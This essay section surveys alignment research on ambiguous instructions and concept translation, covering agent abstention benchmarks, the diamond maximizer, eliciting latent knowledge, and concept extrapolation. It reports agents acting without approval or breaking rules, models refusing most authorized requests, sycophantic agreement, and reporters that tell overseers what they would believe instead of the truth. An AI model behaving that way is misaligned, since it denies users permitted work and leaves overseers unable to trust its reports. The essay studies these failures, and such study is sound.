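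The hospital's instruction is a rule about what the system may not do, and agents seem especially bad at noticing that a rule is unclear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 fully specified tasks and blurred or removed the goal, the background information or the rules. It tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 20,160 runs. With blurred goals, agents finished 25.9% of tasks, down from 77.0% with full instructions. With blurred rules, they still finished 72.3%, but complied with the original rules in only 46.6% of runs, down from 98.7%. An agent can finish a task without working out what a rule means, so an unclear rule doesn't force it to stop.

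When Huang and colleagues removed the rules, compliance fell to 4.7%, and no run both finished the task and complied. Agents can hardly be expected to obey rules that nobody gave them, but the result does show a limit of listing readings, because an instruction with an important rule missing may have only one sensible reading.

### Compliance bias and a checkpoint outside the model

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the term *compliance bias* for the incentive to proceed when proceeding isn't justified. They trace it to three sources. Human raters prefer confident, finished answers to hesitant ones, so training favors confident, finished answers. Benchmarks reward completed tasks, and some graders of web agents give the same score of zero to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card. Companies measure completion rates and speed, which get worse whenever an agent asks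 a question.

Their alternative, *informed abstention*, is a pause that blocks the next action, names what is missing and leads to a way forward. Three conditions trigger it:

- The agent lacks information that the action requires, such as which Sarah to pay. It should ask for exactly that.
- The agent can't confirm something that it is relying on, such as whether a server has restarted. It should make one limited check, then hand over to a person if that fails.
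- The agent is about to do something consequential that the user hasn't specifically approved. It should state what it will do and ask for approval.

To test this, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian wrote 144 scenarios in personnel management and server maintenance. The agent should pause in the 120 hazardous scenarios. In the 24 safe ones, the user had already supplied whatever was needed. They tested seven models under three conditions, and describe the models as seven families, though they come from only four developers. The baseline prompt told the model to be efficient and "not delay". A second prompt asked it to avoid guessing and to make sure users wanted sensitive actions. In the third condition, a separate program checked the agent's tool calls. It blocked calls with missing fields, used another model to judge whether the user had given approval, and checked afterwards whether the action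 had worked.

In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of hazardous scenarios in which the agent paused or flagged a problem, and the second is the percentage of safe ones in which it did the task.

| Model | Baseline | Cautious prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 79.2 | 83.3 / 4.2 | 90.0 / 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3 / 70.8 | 77.5 / 79.2 | 90.0 / 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 / 91.7 | 63.3 / 83.3 | 87.5 / 75.0 |
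| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2 / 25.0 | 75.8 / 4.2 | 90.8 / 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 / 29.2 | 75.8 / 8.3 | 90.0 / 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 45.8 | 81.7 / 62.5 | 90.8 / 91.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2 / 54.2 | 77.5 / 66.7 | 88.3 / 83.3 |

With the checkpoint, the agents blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and carried out 75–92% of authorized ones. The cautious prompt had much less predictable effects. It made GPT-4o safer, but the model then completed only one of the 24 safe tasks. The two Claude models refused most authorized requests even at baseline. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian count this as a second form of compliance bias, but the term fits poorly because refusing an approved request is the opposite of proceeding too readily.

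The paper calls its evaluation preliminary, with good reason. The scenarios consist of 24 originals and their paraphrases, run in a simulated environment. The baseline prompt pushed models to proceed, so it probably exaggerates how often they would proceed without that push. The checkpoint condition also included an instruction not to ask again once the user had approved. That instruction could account for some of the improvement over the cautious prompt, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from the checkpoint's. The paper attributes the remaining 9–12.5% of hazardous scenarios to agents that declined before calling any tool. If that's right, the scoring missed some safe refusals, and the checkpoint let through fewer dangerous actions than the table suggests.

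### The cost of stopping too often

A system that asks about everything would pass any test that counts only dangerous actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured both acting without asking and asking needlessly. In 38.8% of runs with an ambiguous task, agents changed something before asking. On clear tasks, the rate of needless questions ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first in AgentAbstain. How often a system asks is therefore a poor measure of its judgment. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask useful questions, found that methods that asked at similar rates could differ substantially in how well they recognized when a question was needed.

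Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian expect companies to err towards too few pauses, because users complain about questions immediately, while the damage from an unauthorized action may surface much later and be hard to trace. That seems plausible for payroll. In a hospital, needless pauses can also do serious harm, since patients may be waiting for treatment while the system asks what "living" means, even though every reading leads to the same action. This is a strong reason to flag an ambiguity only when it changes the action.

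### Which gaps the tests cover

Most of these tests cover missing details. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, removes information such as the goal from clear programming problems. AM-Bench blurs or removes parts of complete tasks, and Ji and colleagues decide on the correct action before making the instruction vague. In each case there is an answer that the imagined user could supply at once. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's other two triggers concern missing facts and permission, which can arise even when everyone agrees on what the instruction means.

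AbstentionBench comes closer to testing unsettled concepts, because some of its questions have no agreed answer. Models did well on many of the questions with unknown answers, but a model can learn that a famous problem is unsolved from what people have written about it, and no such writing exists about the suspended ward. None of the tests focuses on unfamiliar instances.

A checkpoint like Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's might still stop the kidney operation, because removing an organ is consequential enough to need approval. But the request could read "remove left kidney, donor deceased", with every required field filled in, and a busy doctor might well approve it. The checkpoint would catch the splintered concept only if someone had foreseen the problem and put "deceased" on its list of terms to question.

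Listing readings could catch it without such foresight, provided the system distinguishes present activity from future recovery. A missing concept is harder to detect. Suppose it matters a great deal to suspended patients that doctors wake them for a week each year to see their children. The hospital's instruction covers only treatment and organs, so no reading of it requires waking anyone, and the system would find no disagreement between readings to flag.

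## Finding the human concept in the system's model of the world

Even if the hospital system notices that "living patient" may not fit the suspended ward, it still has to work out what the phrase refers to in its own model of the world, which may have no entry for "alive". This is an example of *ontology identification*, the task of finding whatever in a system's model of the world corresponds to a human concept. Much of the early theory uses diamonds as its example because they seem easy to define.

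### The diamond maximizer

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses how to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. To isolate the problem, it assumes the program has unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond has a seemingly exact definition, the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, but the programmer may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of. Even if she does, she may not be able to find them in the program's model of the world.

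She would have the latter problem with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its sensory data. Each explanation is a computer program that predicts, say, the next pixels from a webcam. One of these programs may contain a model of the world that is accurate down to individual atoms, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. The programmer could instead reward the agent for seeing diamonds, but then it would put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam.

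She could also allow only explanations she understands. Suppose she works in 1900 and knows about atoms but not nuclei. She restricts the agent to universes made of indivisible atoms, labels carbon as type 6, and tells it to count type-6 atoms bound to four other type-6 atoms. The agent can now count the diamonds in any future it considers.

Then the agent's experiments reveal nuclear physics. A person would conclude that carbon atoms have parts, but this agent has no hypothesis in which they do. Its simplest remaining explanation is that everything it observes is a simulation running on an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms. It will therefore try to maximize the diamonds outside the simulation and give no value to the ones in our world. Arbital says it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave.

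A modern programmer could write quantum physics into the agent instead. But people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something more fundamental may underlie them. A practical system would also model the world at several levels, representing wings when designing an airplane and atoms when doing chemistry. It could easily find a better way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics. After any such change, the agent's goal might no longer refer to diamonds.

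The agent needs a way to redefine carbon as "a nucleus with six protons" and carry on. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and reports that no formula for it is known. The redefinition can also settle questions nobody meant to settle. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons and is heavier. A definition based on protons includes it and one based on weight doesn't, and someone who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have preferred either. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which becomes a hard question once people think of minds as made of parts and find that chimpanzees have some of those parts.

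Arbital suggests a few starting points, none of them a full solution. One is for programmers to make the agent express its explanations in a language they can read, such as networks of causes and effects. With luck, the best explanation would then have a category for diamonds. But the simplest network might simulate some other program that models the world, and the diamonds would then be as hard to find as before.

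Even if the agent's model has a category for diamonds, the agent still has to identify it. It could search the model for something that matches a description, such as an object bound to four similar objects in a tetrahedron, and repeat the search whenever the model changes. This requires the programmers to guess how future models will represent carbon. Another option is to show the agent labeled photographs and have it value whatever caused them, but a photograph of a diamond has many causes, including the camera and the jeweler who wanted to sell the stone.

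If several things in its model match the concept, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant, but it would first have to find the programmers in that model. If its goal describes them as things made of carbon atoms, an agent that has just discovered quantum fields may be unable to find them.

A commenter on the article objects that the example is misleading because its simplicity tempts people to write the goal by hand, which everyone agrees won't work for real goals. A system that learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same ability to recognize one under a new theory of physics. The criticism is fair and applies to today's language models, which learn the word "diamond" from text. But examples may not settle what exactly such a system has learned.

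### Carrying a goal over from an old model

De Blanc worked out an explicit procedure for rebinding in 2011. It applies to small models with a finite number of states, and works like this:

1. Write down the old model and the new one. In each, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.
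2. Look for two maps. The map $\phi$ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and $\psi$ goes the other way.
3. Score the maps by how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, for example, translate the current state into the old model, take the action there, and translate the result back. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.
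4. Choose the maps with the lowest total error, and value each new state at the average value of the old states that $\phi$ assigns to it.

With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the total error is:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all states. It is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse.

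De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four squares, then learns that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map $\phi$ that his program found was, in rounded form:

| New square | Old square that it maps to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
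| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The old values were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent's goal is still to be at the right end, as most people would expect.

The translation is less accurate than this result suggests. Suppose the agent steps right from the new middle square, which takes it to square 4. If it instead predicts this step through the old model, using de Blanc's maps, it gives square 4 a probability of only 36% and the right end about 50%. The goal still carries over because it depends only on the end square, which both models represent clearly.

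De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. Even with five squares, the search got stuck on several inferior solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

Splitting the middle square between the two old squares was harmless because both were worth 0. Splitting is a more serious problem when the old states differ in value. Suppose the hospital's old model has only living patients, whose monitors show activity, and dead ones, whose monitors are silent and who never come back. The new model adds suspended patients, who resemble the dead in having silent monitors and the living in being able to recover. The map with the lowest error might well split them between the two. If it split them evenly, a suspended patient would be worth half as much as a living one. That figure would come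 from a trade-off between two kinds of prediction error, and it would hide the fact that nobody had decided what such a patient was worth.

### Whether different learners form the same concepts

Translation would be easier if the system already had the concept. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, associated with John Wentworth, different learners that model the same world tend to form many of the same concepts, because some summaries are useful to almost any learner. For example, anyone predicting how a gas will behave is better off tracking its temperature than the position of every molecule. If the hypothesis is right, a capable system probably already has concepts close to "diamond" and perhaps "alive", and the remaining task is to find them.

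Some evidence from language models supports this idea. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite several studies in which human concepts correspond to directions in a model's internal activations, so that moving along a direction means having more of the concept. They also cite work on *sparse autoencoders*, which convert a model's activations into features that people can interpret. In another study they cite, researchers trained a model to predict what people do in experiments, and could then use its internal representations to predict the brain activity of people doing the same task.

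This is encouraging for finding human concepts in language models, but it supports the hypothesis itself less strongly. These models learned from human writing or behavior, so they may have picked up their concepts from us. A system that learned about bodies from raw brain scans would be a better test.

Evidence also suggests that learners form only the concepts their tasks require. The image model described earlier, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, had features that barely distinguished dogs from cats. A defender of the hypothesis could plausibly reply that a learner with a richer task would have needed the distinction. But even if learners converged on the same concept for ordinary cases, that would not settle how it applies to unusual ones. For example, two chemists can have the same concept of carbon and no view on whether a diamond maximizer should count carbon-14.

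### The diamond in the vault

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed a version of the problem for systems that learn. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It can predict what the security cameras will show under any plan, and its internal model may also track where the diamond is. But the people in charge see only the camera footage, and a burglar could take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens.

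The overseers want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer. ARC called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, because the fact is latent, meaning hidden from the people asking. The obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions, on cases where people know the answer. This could produce at least two very different reporters. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the system's model corresponds to the diamond and reports where it is. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

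| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy burglary | Empty stand | No | No |
| Burglary with a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters get them right. If the third case were in the training data, people would probably label it "yes" and so reward the simulator. They could install more cameras or send someone to check the vault, but they would still reward the simulator in any case that fooled them.

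In the hospital, doctors might ask whether the patient in bed 14 will ever wake up. A direct translator would give the system's real forecast. A simulator trained on the judgments of doctors who had never heard of suspension would report that people with flat lines don't wake up.

ARC limited its problem to questions with definite answers, such as whether the patient will wake up. There is reason to doubt that any method could go much further without being told what people value. Suppose a method could use a set of labeled cases to produce a reporter that never wrongly answers "yes" and that settles at least one new case. People could add that case to the training data and run the method again. If this worked every time, a small set of factual labels would eventually settle every question, including whether a suspended patient is alive, and it is hard to see where the information needed to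 do that would come from.

The method could avoid this by having the reporter say "unclear" where the question no longer has a definite answer, and the system could look for plans that keep the diamond clearly safe. But the method would need a way to determine where to stop, and that can also depend on what people care about. Turning a diamond into its mirror image does no harm, but a dog whose molecules had all been mirrored might pass every ordinary test of health and then starve, because it couldn't digest any food on Earth.

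### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) defined the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows from each variable to the ones it influences. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects all three, but the developers have no measurement of it, so they can't base a reward directly on whether the sun was shining.

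They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the system's own best guess. For a question about a variable $Y$, the answer $y$ is honest if, for every alternative $\hat{y}$,

$$\Pr_A(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \ge \Pr_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations})$$

where $\Pr_A$ stands for the system's own beliefs. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful. Under certain technical conditions, the two come to the same thing for a capable enough system with enough information, so rewarding true answers looks like a sensible way to get honest ones.

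One problem is that evaluators make mistakes. Friedl and colleagues show that if a system can learn to predict the mistakes made during training, it has to repeat them to get the highest reward, so every system that performs perfectly is dishonest.

The paper's main theorem covers the more hopeful case in which the evaluator is always right during training. If the evaluator would still be wrong in some situation outside training, and the training method does not distinguish between systems that perform perfectly, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. In the paper's summary, no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest system.

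The proof compares two goals. Let $D$ be the system's answer, $y^*$ the most probable true answer given what the system observes, and $E$ the answer that the evaluator believes to be correct:

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde{U} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = E \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

During training, the evaluator is always right, so $E = y^*$ and the same answers are best for both goals. A system that pursues $\tilde{U}$ perfectly everywhere therefore gets a perfect training score, and a method with no preference among perfect scorers may produce it. In at least one situation outside training, $E \ne y^*$, and there the system gives the evaluator's wrong answer instead of its own best guess.

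The argument is sound, but the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training could produce a simulator, but not how likely that is. Much the same argument applies to anything a system learns from examples, and Friedl and colleagues derive the theorem from a more general one about goals.

In practice, training methods also favor some perfectly scoring models over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. This might favor honesty if reporting from the system's own model of the world is simpler than modeling a person's errors. But a direct translator has to map the system's concepts to ours, and the mapping gets longer as those concepts get stranger. A language model has already learned a great deal about what people believe, so for advanced systems the simulator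 may be simpler than the translator.

The theorem also doesn't address the diamond maximizer's problem. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system's model and the real world have the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This makes their negative result more worrying, since honesty isn't guaranteed even when the problem of translating between human concepts and the system's model is already solved. It also means that a solution to their problem might not help with a system that has no variable for "alive". They ask what an honest answer about a variable would be if that variable "does not map to anything in your world model".

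Developers can still look for ways around the theorem. They can make evaluators reliable in more situations, which leaves fewer cases where a simulator would go wrong, or find a training method that favors the translator. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on the system's internals as well as its behavior.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

Harris and colleagues try to use the tendency to simulate evaluators. In their method, *evaluation-conditioned training*, each training example carries a label describing the evaluator, including the evaluator's faults. When people use the model, they give it a label describing a much better evaluator that did not appear in training. If the model has learned to produce what each evaluator wants, it should apply what it has learned about good evaluators.

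The first experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on political articles written from four positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each article labeled by position. The model was then given the label "UNBIASED" and asked to argue opposite sides of the same issues. Its pairs of answers were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with random labels.

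However, the original model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels reversed a little under half of the drop in score that the biased articles had caused. The grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the results as only a rough indication.

The second experiment was about flattery. Qwen2.5 7B saw one-digit addition problems with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with the user earned $s$, a number between 0.5 and 1.5. The label indicated how easily swayed the evaluator was. At the end, the model was given a label it hadn't seen before, for an evaluator that couldn't be swayed at all.

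With correct labels, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without labels, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Six of the nine training runs worked well, but the other three produced models about as flattering as the original.

The design also made the task easier than it sounds. Whenever $s$ was below 1, which was half of its range, the honest answer earned a higher reward. If all values of $s$ were equally common, agreeing with a wrong answer and correcting it both earned an average reward of 1. A model without labels therefore had nothing to gain from correcting users, but labels let a model learn when correcting them earned a higher reward. To follow the new label, the model then had to show more of a behavior that training had already rewarded.

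People could check all the facts in both experiments, such as the sum of 3 and 4. In the vault, the developers would have to describe an evaluator who always knows where the diamond is, and rely on the model to interpret that description as they do. The theorem still applies to that step, because a model could behave perfectly under every label it had seen and still misinterpret the new one.

### Reading the answer from inside

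Researchers can also look for the answer in the system's activations, usually with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes those activations as input. In studies cited by Lang and Forré and by Harris and colleagues, probes could often correctly classify statements as true or false even when the model's output was false or misleading. In those cases, the model seems to have contained information that was missing from its output.

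But a probe usually learns from labeled statements, and people can label only the statements they can judge. For these, "true" and "what people would believe" usually coincide, so a probe may pick up either one. Looking inside the system gets around the theorem's restriction to behavior, but it doesn't supply labels for the burglary with the photograph. It does let researchers compare several probes that agree on the easy cases and see where they disagree. Friedl and colleagues add that a system may not have beliefs in a form anyone can interpret.

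Experimenters can get the missing labels by building a model with a known fault. The Alice and Bob experiments described earlier did this, and a detector that did well on one model did much worse on the other. Those detectors had to detect when a model was using the faulty rule, which is easier than extracting the right answer from the model. If even success at the easier task depends so much on the model, a probe that works in one system may well fail in the next.

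### What human ratings can pin down

A system could also learn what people value from their ratings, even when they misunderstand what they are rating. Lang and Forré work out when this is possible. They assume that a person judges an outcome by its features, each with a fixed weight. If $\lambda$ lists how strongly each feature is really present and $R$ lists the weights, the outcome's true value is $\lambda \cdot R$. The person sees only part of the outcome or misreads it, and believes the feature strengths are $\varepsilon$, so she rates it $\varepsilon \cdot R$. Someone who knows what she believed can infer the weights from her ratings.

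In their example, a child called Alice cares about four things in a story: rule-breaking ($r_1$), non-linear storytelling ($r_2$), scariness ($r_3$) and moral lessons ($r_4$). She rates four stories:

$$\begin{aligned} r_1 + r_4 &= -3 \\ r_2 + r_4 &= 1 \\ r_3 + r_4 &= 0 \\ 3r_2 + 2r_4 &= 4 \end{aligned}$$

The second and fourth equations give $r_2 = 2$ and $r_4 = -1$, and the others then give $r_1 = -2$ and $r_3 = 1$. Alice likes non-linear storytelling and scary stories, and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. Four ratings are enough to work out how much she would like any other story, if only these four features matter to her.

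The weights may remain ambiguous if the ratings don't cover enough. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true feature list of every possible outcome is some combination of the lists that the person *believed* she was rating. She can be wrong about some examples. Suppose she is checking code and misses a security flaw in one program but notices one in another. The system can still infer from her ratings how much she dislikes flaws, provided it knows which one she missed. If she never notices any, her ratings are compatible with a goal that rewards flaws.

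In practice, nobody has a complete list of a person's features. Lang and Forré suggest using an AI model's internal features $\hat{\lambda}$ instead. This works only if there is a linear translation $\Psi$ from the model's features to the person's, one that also carries a simulation $\hat{\varepsilon}$ of her beliefs over to her real beliefs:

$$\Psi\hat{\lambda} = \lambda, \qquad \Psi\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon$$

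Nobody has to know what $\Psi$ is, as long as it exists. The studies of directions in language models give some reason to hope that it does, at least approximately.

A translation by itself guarantees only that the person's real goal is among those that fit her ratings. The AI model's features may capture many distinctions that hers don't, which can leave more goals that fit than her own features would. To narrow them down to one, the rated examples also have to cover the AI model's features. If possible outcomes vary in 10,000 independent ways in those features, and nothing else is known about the weights, this takes at least 10,000 ratings.

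The simulation of her beliefs also has to include her mistakes. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it.

Their mathematics also shows what goes wrong with a splintered concept. Suppose the value of protecting a patient depends on whether she has heart or brain activity now, with weight $r_a$, and on whether she can recover, with weight $r_c$. To keep things simple, suppose every patient in the hospital's records had both features or neither. If the committee gave the first group a value of 10 and the second a value of 0, the records show only that:

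$$r_a + r_c = 10$$

A suspended patient can recover but has no activity, so her value is $r_c$. It could be 10, in which case she deserves the same protection as anyone else, or 0, in which case she deserves none. Adding a thousand more ordinary patients would not determine $r_c$, because each produces the same equation.

A single rating of a patient like her would settle the question, and the hospital may already have similar evidence. Doctors try to revive hypothermia victims, which suggests $r_c$ is high. But to apply the same weight to the ward, the system would have to assume that six years in that state is no different from an afternoon, and the committee has never said whether the length of time matters.

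## Extending a concept to cases it was not made for

Since the hospital's records don't settle whether a suspended patient counts as alive, the system has to extend the concept of a living patient beyond the cases that defined it. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who worked together at Aligned AI, call this *concept extrapolation*.

They divide the task into two steps. First the system generates several extensions of the concept that all fit the old cases, and then someone chooses among them. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said that the bigger challenge may be getting the right extension onto the list. If a system is choosing between making people happy and making videos of happy people, he thinks most of the work is done.

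The old cases usually define the concept by example. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* calls this *ostensive definition*. Someone points out examples, and the learner generalizes from them, as children do with many concepts. The hospital's records define "alive" this way, through thousands of patients whom doctors treated as living or dead.

### Concepts with one extension, several or none

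A car in a new color is obviously still a car, so it is at the easy end of Armstrong's continuum. Changes of ontology are at the other end, where it may be unclear what to do.

Even when an ontology changes, there can be only one reasonable way to extend a concept. The concepts of energy and mass had to change when physicists adopted relativity, but Armstrong thinks there was no real choice about how. Temperature has two successors: the quantity that physicists define using energy and entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no successors, although that theory's prediction that a rock will sink in a pond still holds.

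Moral concepts usually leave more choice about how to extend them. According to Armstrong, people's feelings about fairness vary widely depending on how a situation is described. Legal equality preserves some of those feelings and drops others, and a society that started again might arrive at something else. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because it is usually clear who is human. They would be harder to apply if Neanderthals were still around, and people already disagree about whether they apply to embryos and fetuses. Armstrong suggests that a society could sometimes protect a principle by not creating the cases that would undermine it. The hospital could stop suspending people, but that would not resolve the cases of the forty it has already suspended.

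He has also tried to define the problem mathematically. *Model splintering formalism* describes a model of the world as a set of features $F$, a set of environments $E$ and a probability distribution $Q$. A *refinement* is a better model, which may have extra features. A map $q$ turns its environments back into old ones by ignoring the extra detail. If people defined a reward $R$ in the old model, then a new reward $R^*$ is a *refactoring* of it if the two agree on every old case $e^*$:

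$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$$

Armstrong's example is a system that counts red objects. In training, every red object is also smooth, cube-shaped and dark at night, while every blue one is furry, egg-shaped and luminous. Once the system can perceive all four features, it could count any of them, or any mixture whose weights add up to 1:

$$R^* = \alpha R_{\text{red}} + \beta R_{\text{smooth}} + \gamma R_{\text{cube}} + \delta R_{\text{dark}}$$

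All these rewards agree until someone introduces a furry red cube, which is worth $1-\beta$. Armstrong says a reward has splintered when its natural refactorings disagree about the new environments. He does not define "natural" precisely, and said on AXRP that the formalism may be useful only as a thinking tool. As with the hospital's records, more examples of the old kind would not determine the weights.

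### Training classifiers to disagree

The lion-and-husky problem is similar to the earlier example of wolves and foxes. Every training photograph shows either a lion on sand or a husky on snow, so a classifier can classify them by either the animal or the background. An ordinary ensemble doesn't help much, because all its members tend to learn whichever feature is simpler.

Two methods from 2022 force classifiers to find different solutions. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, presented DivDis, which gives one network several outputs, called heads. Each head learns from the labeled photographs. The researchers also supply unlabeled photographs of the new kind, such as lions on snow, and train the heads to give different answers about them. Training minimizes:

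$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

The first term measures each head's errors on the labeled photographs. The second is the *mutual information* between two heads on the unlabeled ones, meaning how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The third discourages a head from giving every new photograph the same label. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms.

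Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not ensure that they use different features, because a head that always gave the opposite of the first head's answer would disagree every time while using the same feature. Suppose the new photographs are split equally between lions on sand, lions on snow, huskies on sand and huskies on snow. A head that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the background will agree on half of them. Neither answer helps to predict the other, so their mutual information is zero, whereas for a head and its opposite it is as high as possible.

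DivDis chooses a head by having a person label the photographs on which the heads differ most. One photograph of a lion on snow could be enough. When the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with 4 labels beat two other methods that used 128. Lee and colleagues also tested it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background improved by over 15% when they tuned the method without background labels.

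The other method, D-BAT, trains separate models one after another. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, found that training them together was unstable. The second model learns from the labeled photographs but pays a penalty for each unlabeled one:

$$-\log\big(p_1(\text{lion})\,p_2(\text{husky}) + p_1(\text{husky})\,p_2(\text{lion})\big)$$

The penalty is 1.71 if both models assign a 90% probability to a photograph showing a lion, but 0.20 if the second model instead assigns 90% to a husky. The method therefore pushes the models toward different predictions on every unlabeled photograph, including any with an obvious answer. Pagliardini and colleagues also assume that a single rule labels both the old and the new data correctly. This is true of lions, but for a splintered concept there may be no correct labels until somebody decides on them.

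Both methods need examples of the new situation before training. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) builds on D-BAT but does not need a separate set of them. This makes the approach more practical, but Armstrong's experience suggests that the new examples were useful. In one of his experiments, every training image showed either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is also a feature that a classifier could use. Images of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom can differ, whereas images with the left halves swapped would suggest a different division. Without new images, a system needs another way to decide which features might vary separately.

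In the hospital, charts from the suspended ward could serve as the unlabeled examples. One head might learn to detect brain activity and another the ability to recover, if the charts recorded both. But the experiments show only that a system can find a known answer with very few questions.

### The coin at the end of the level

The same problem arises for actions in CoinRun, a simple platform game. An agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, which in training is always at the far right of the level. Franklin and colleagues describe how agents tended to ignore the coin and run to the right when researchers moved it. In training, going for the coin and going for the end of the level earned the same reward, so the agents had no reason to prefer either goal.

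In 2022, Armstrong said Aligned AI thought its methods for images would also work on CoinRun. The company later claimed to have solved CoinRun, but no independent test appears to be public, so the claim is weak evidence for now.

Even a confirmed success might not show that the agent had worked out which goal the designers meant. Armstrong himself suggests that an agent could score perfectly by satisfying both possible goals, collecting the coin and then running to the end. A better test would use levels where the agent has time for only one of the two. Interpreting the result would also require knowing whether the agent had seen levels with the coin elsewhere, and whether anyone had told it that the coin might be important. The designers always knew that they wanted the coin, so CoinRun is an unfamiliar instance, and solving it wouldn't show that a system can handle a splintered concept.

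### Three extensions of "alive"

Suppose the hospital system has completed the first step and found three extensions of "living." Two were described earlier: *present function* (a patient's heart or brain is working now) and *capacity to recover* (it is working now or doctors can restart it). Under the third, *continuing identity*, a patient whose heart or brain must be restarted counts as living only if she would wake up with most of her memories and character.

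All three extensions include "working now" because each has to fit the records, in which doctors treat people with severe dementia as living even after they have lost most of their memories. An extension based on memory alone would not fit the records of these patients.

| Patient | Present function | Capacity to recover | Continuing identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe dementia, heart beating | Alive | Alive | Alive |
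| Died in a car crash last year | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Suspended, memories intact | Dead | Alive | Alive |
| Suspended, memories lost | Dead | Alive | Dead |

### Rules for choosing

The most cautious rule is to treat someone as alive if any extension counts her as alive. This protects everyone on the ward, but the man who needs a kidney does not get one. The result also depends on which extensions the system considers. If it added one that counts anyone future medicine might revive as alive, the rule would stop almost all transplants from the dead.

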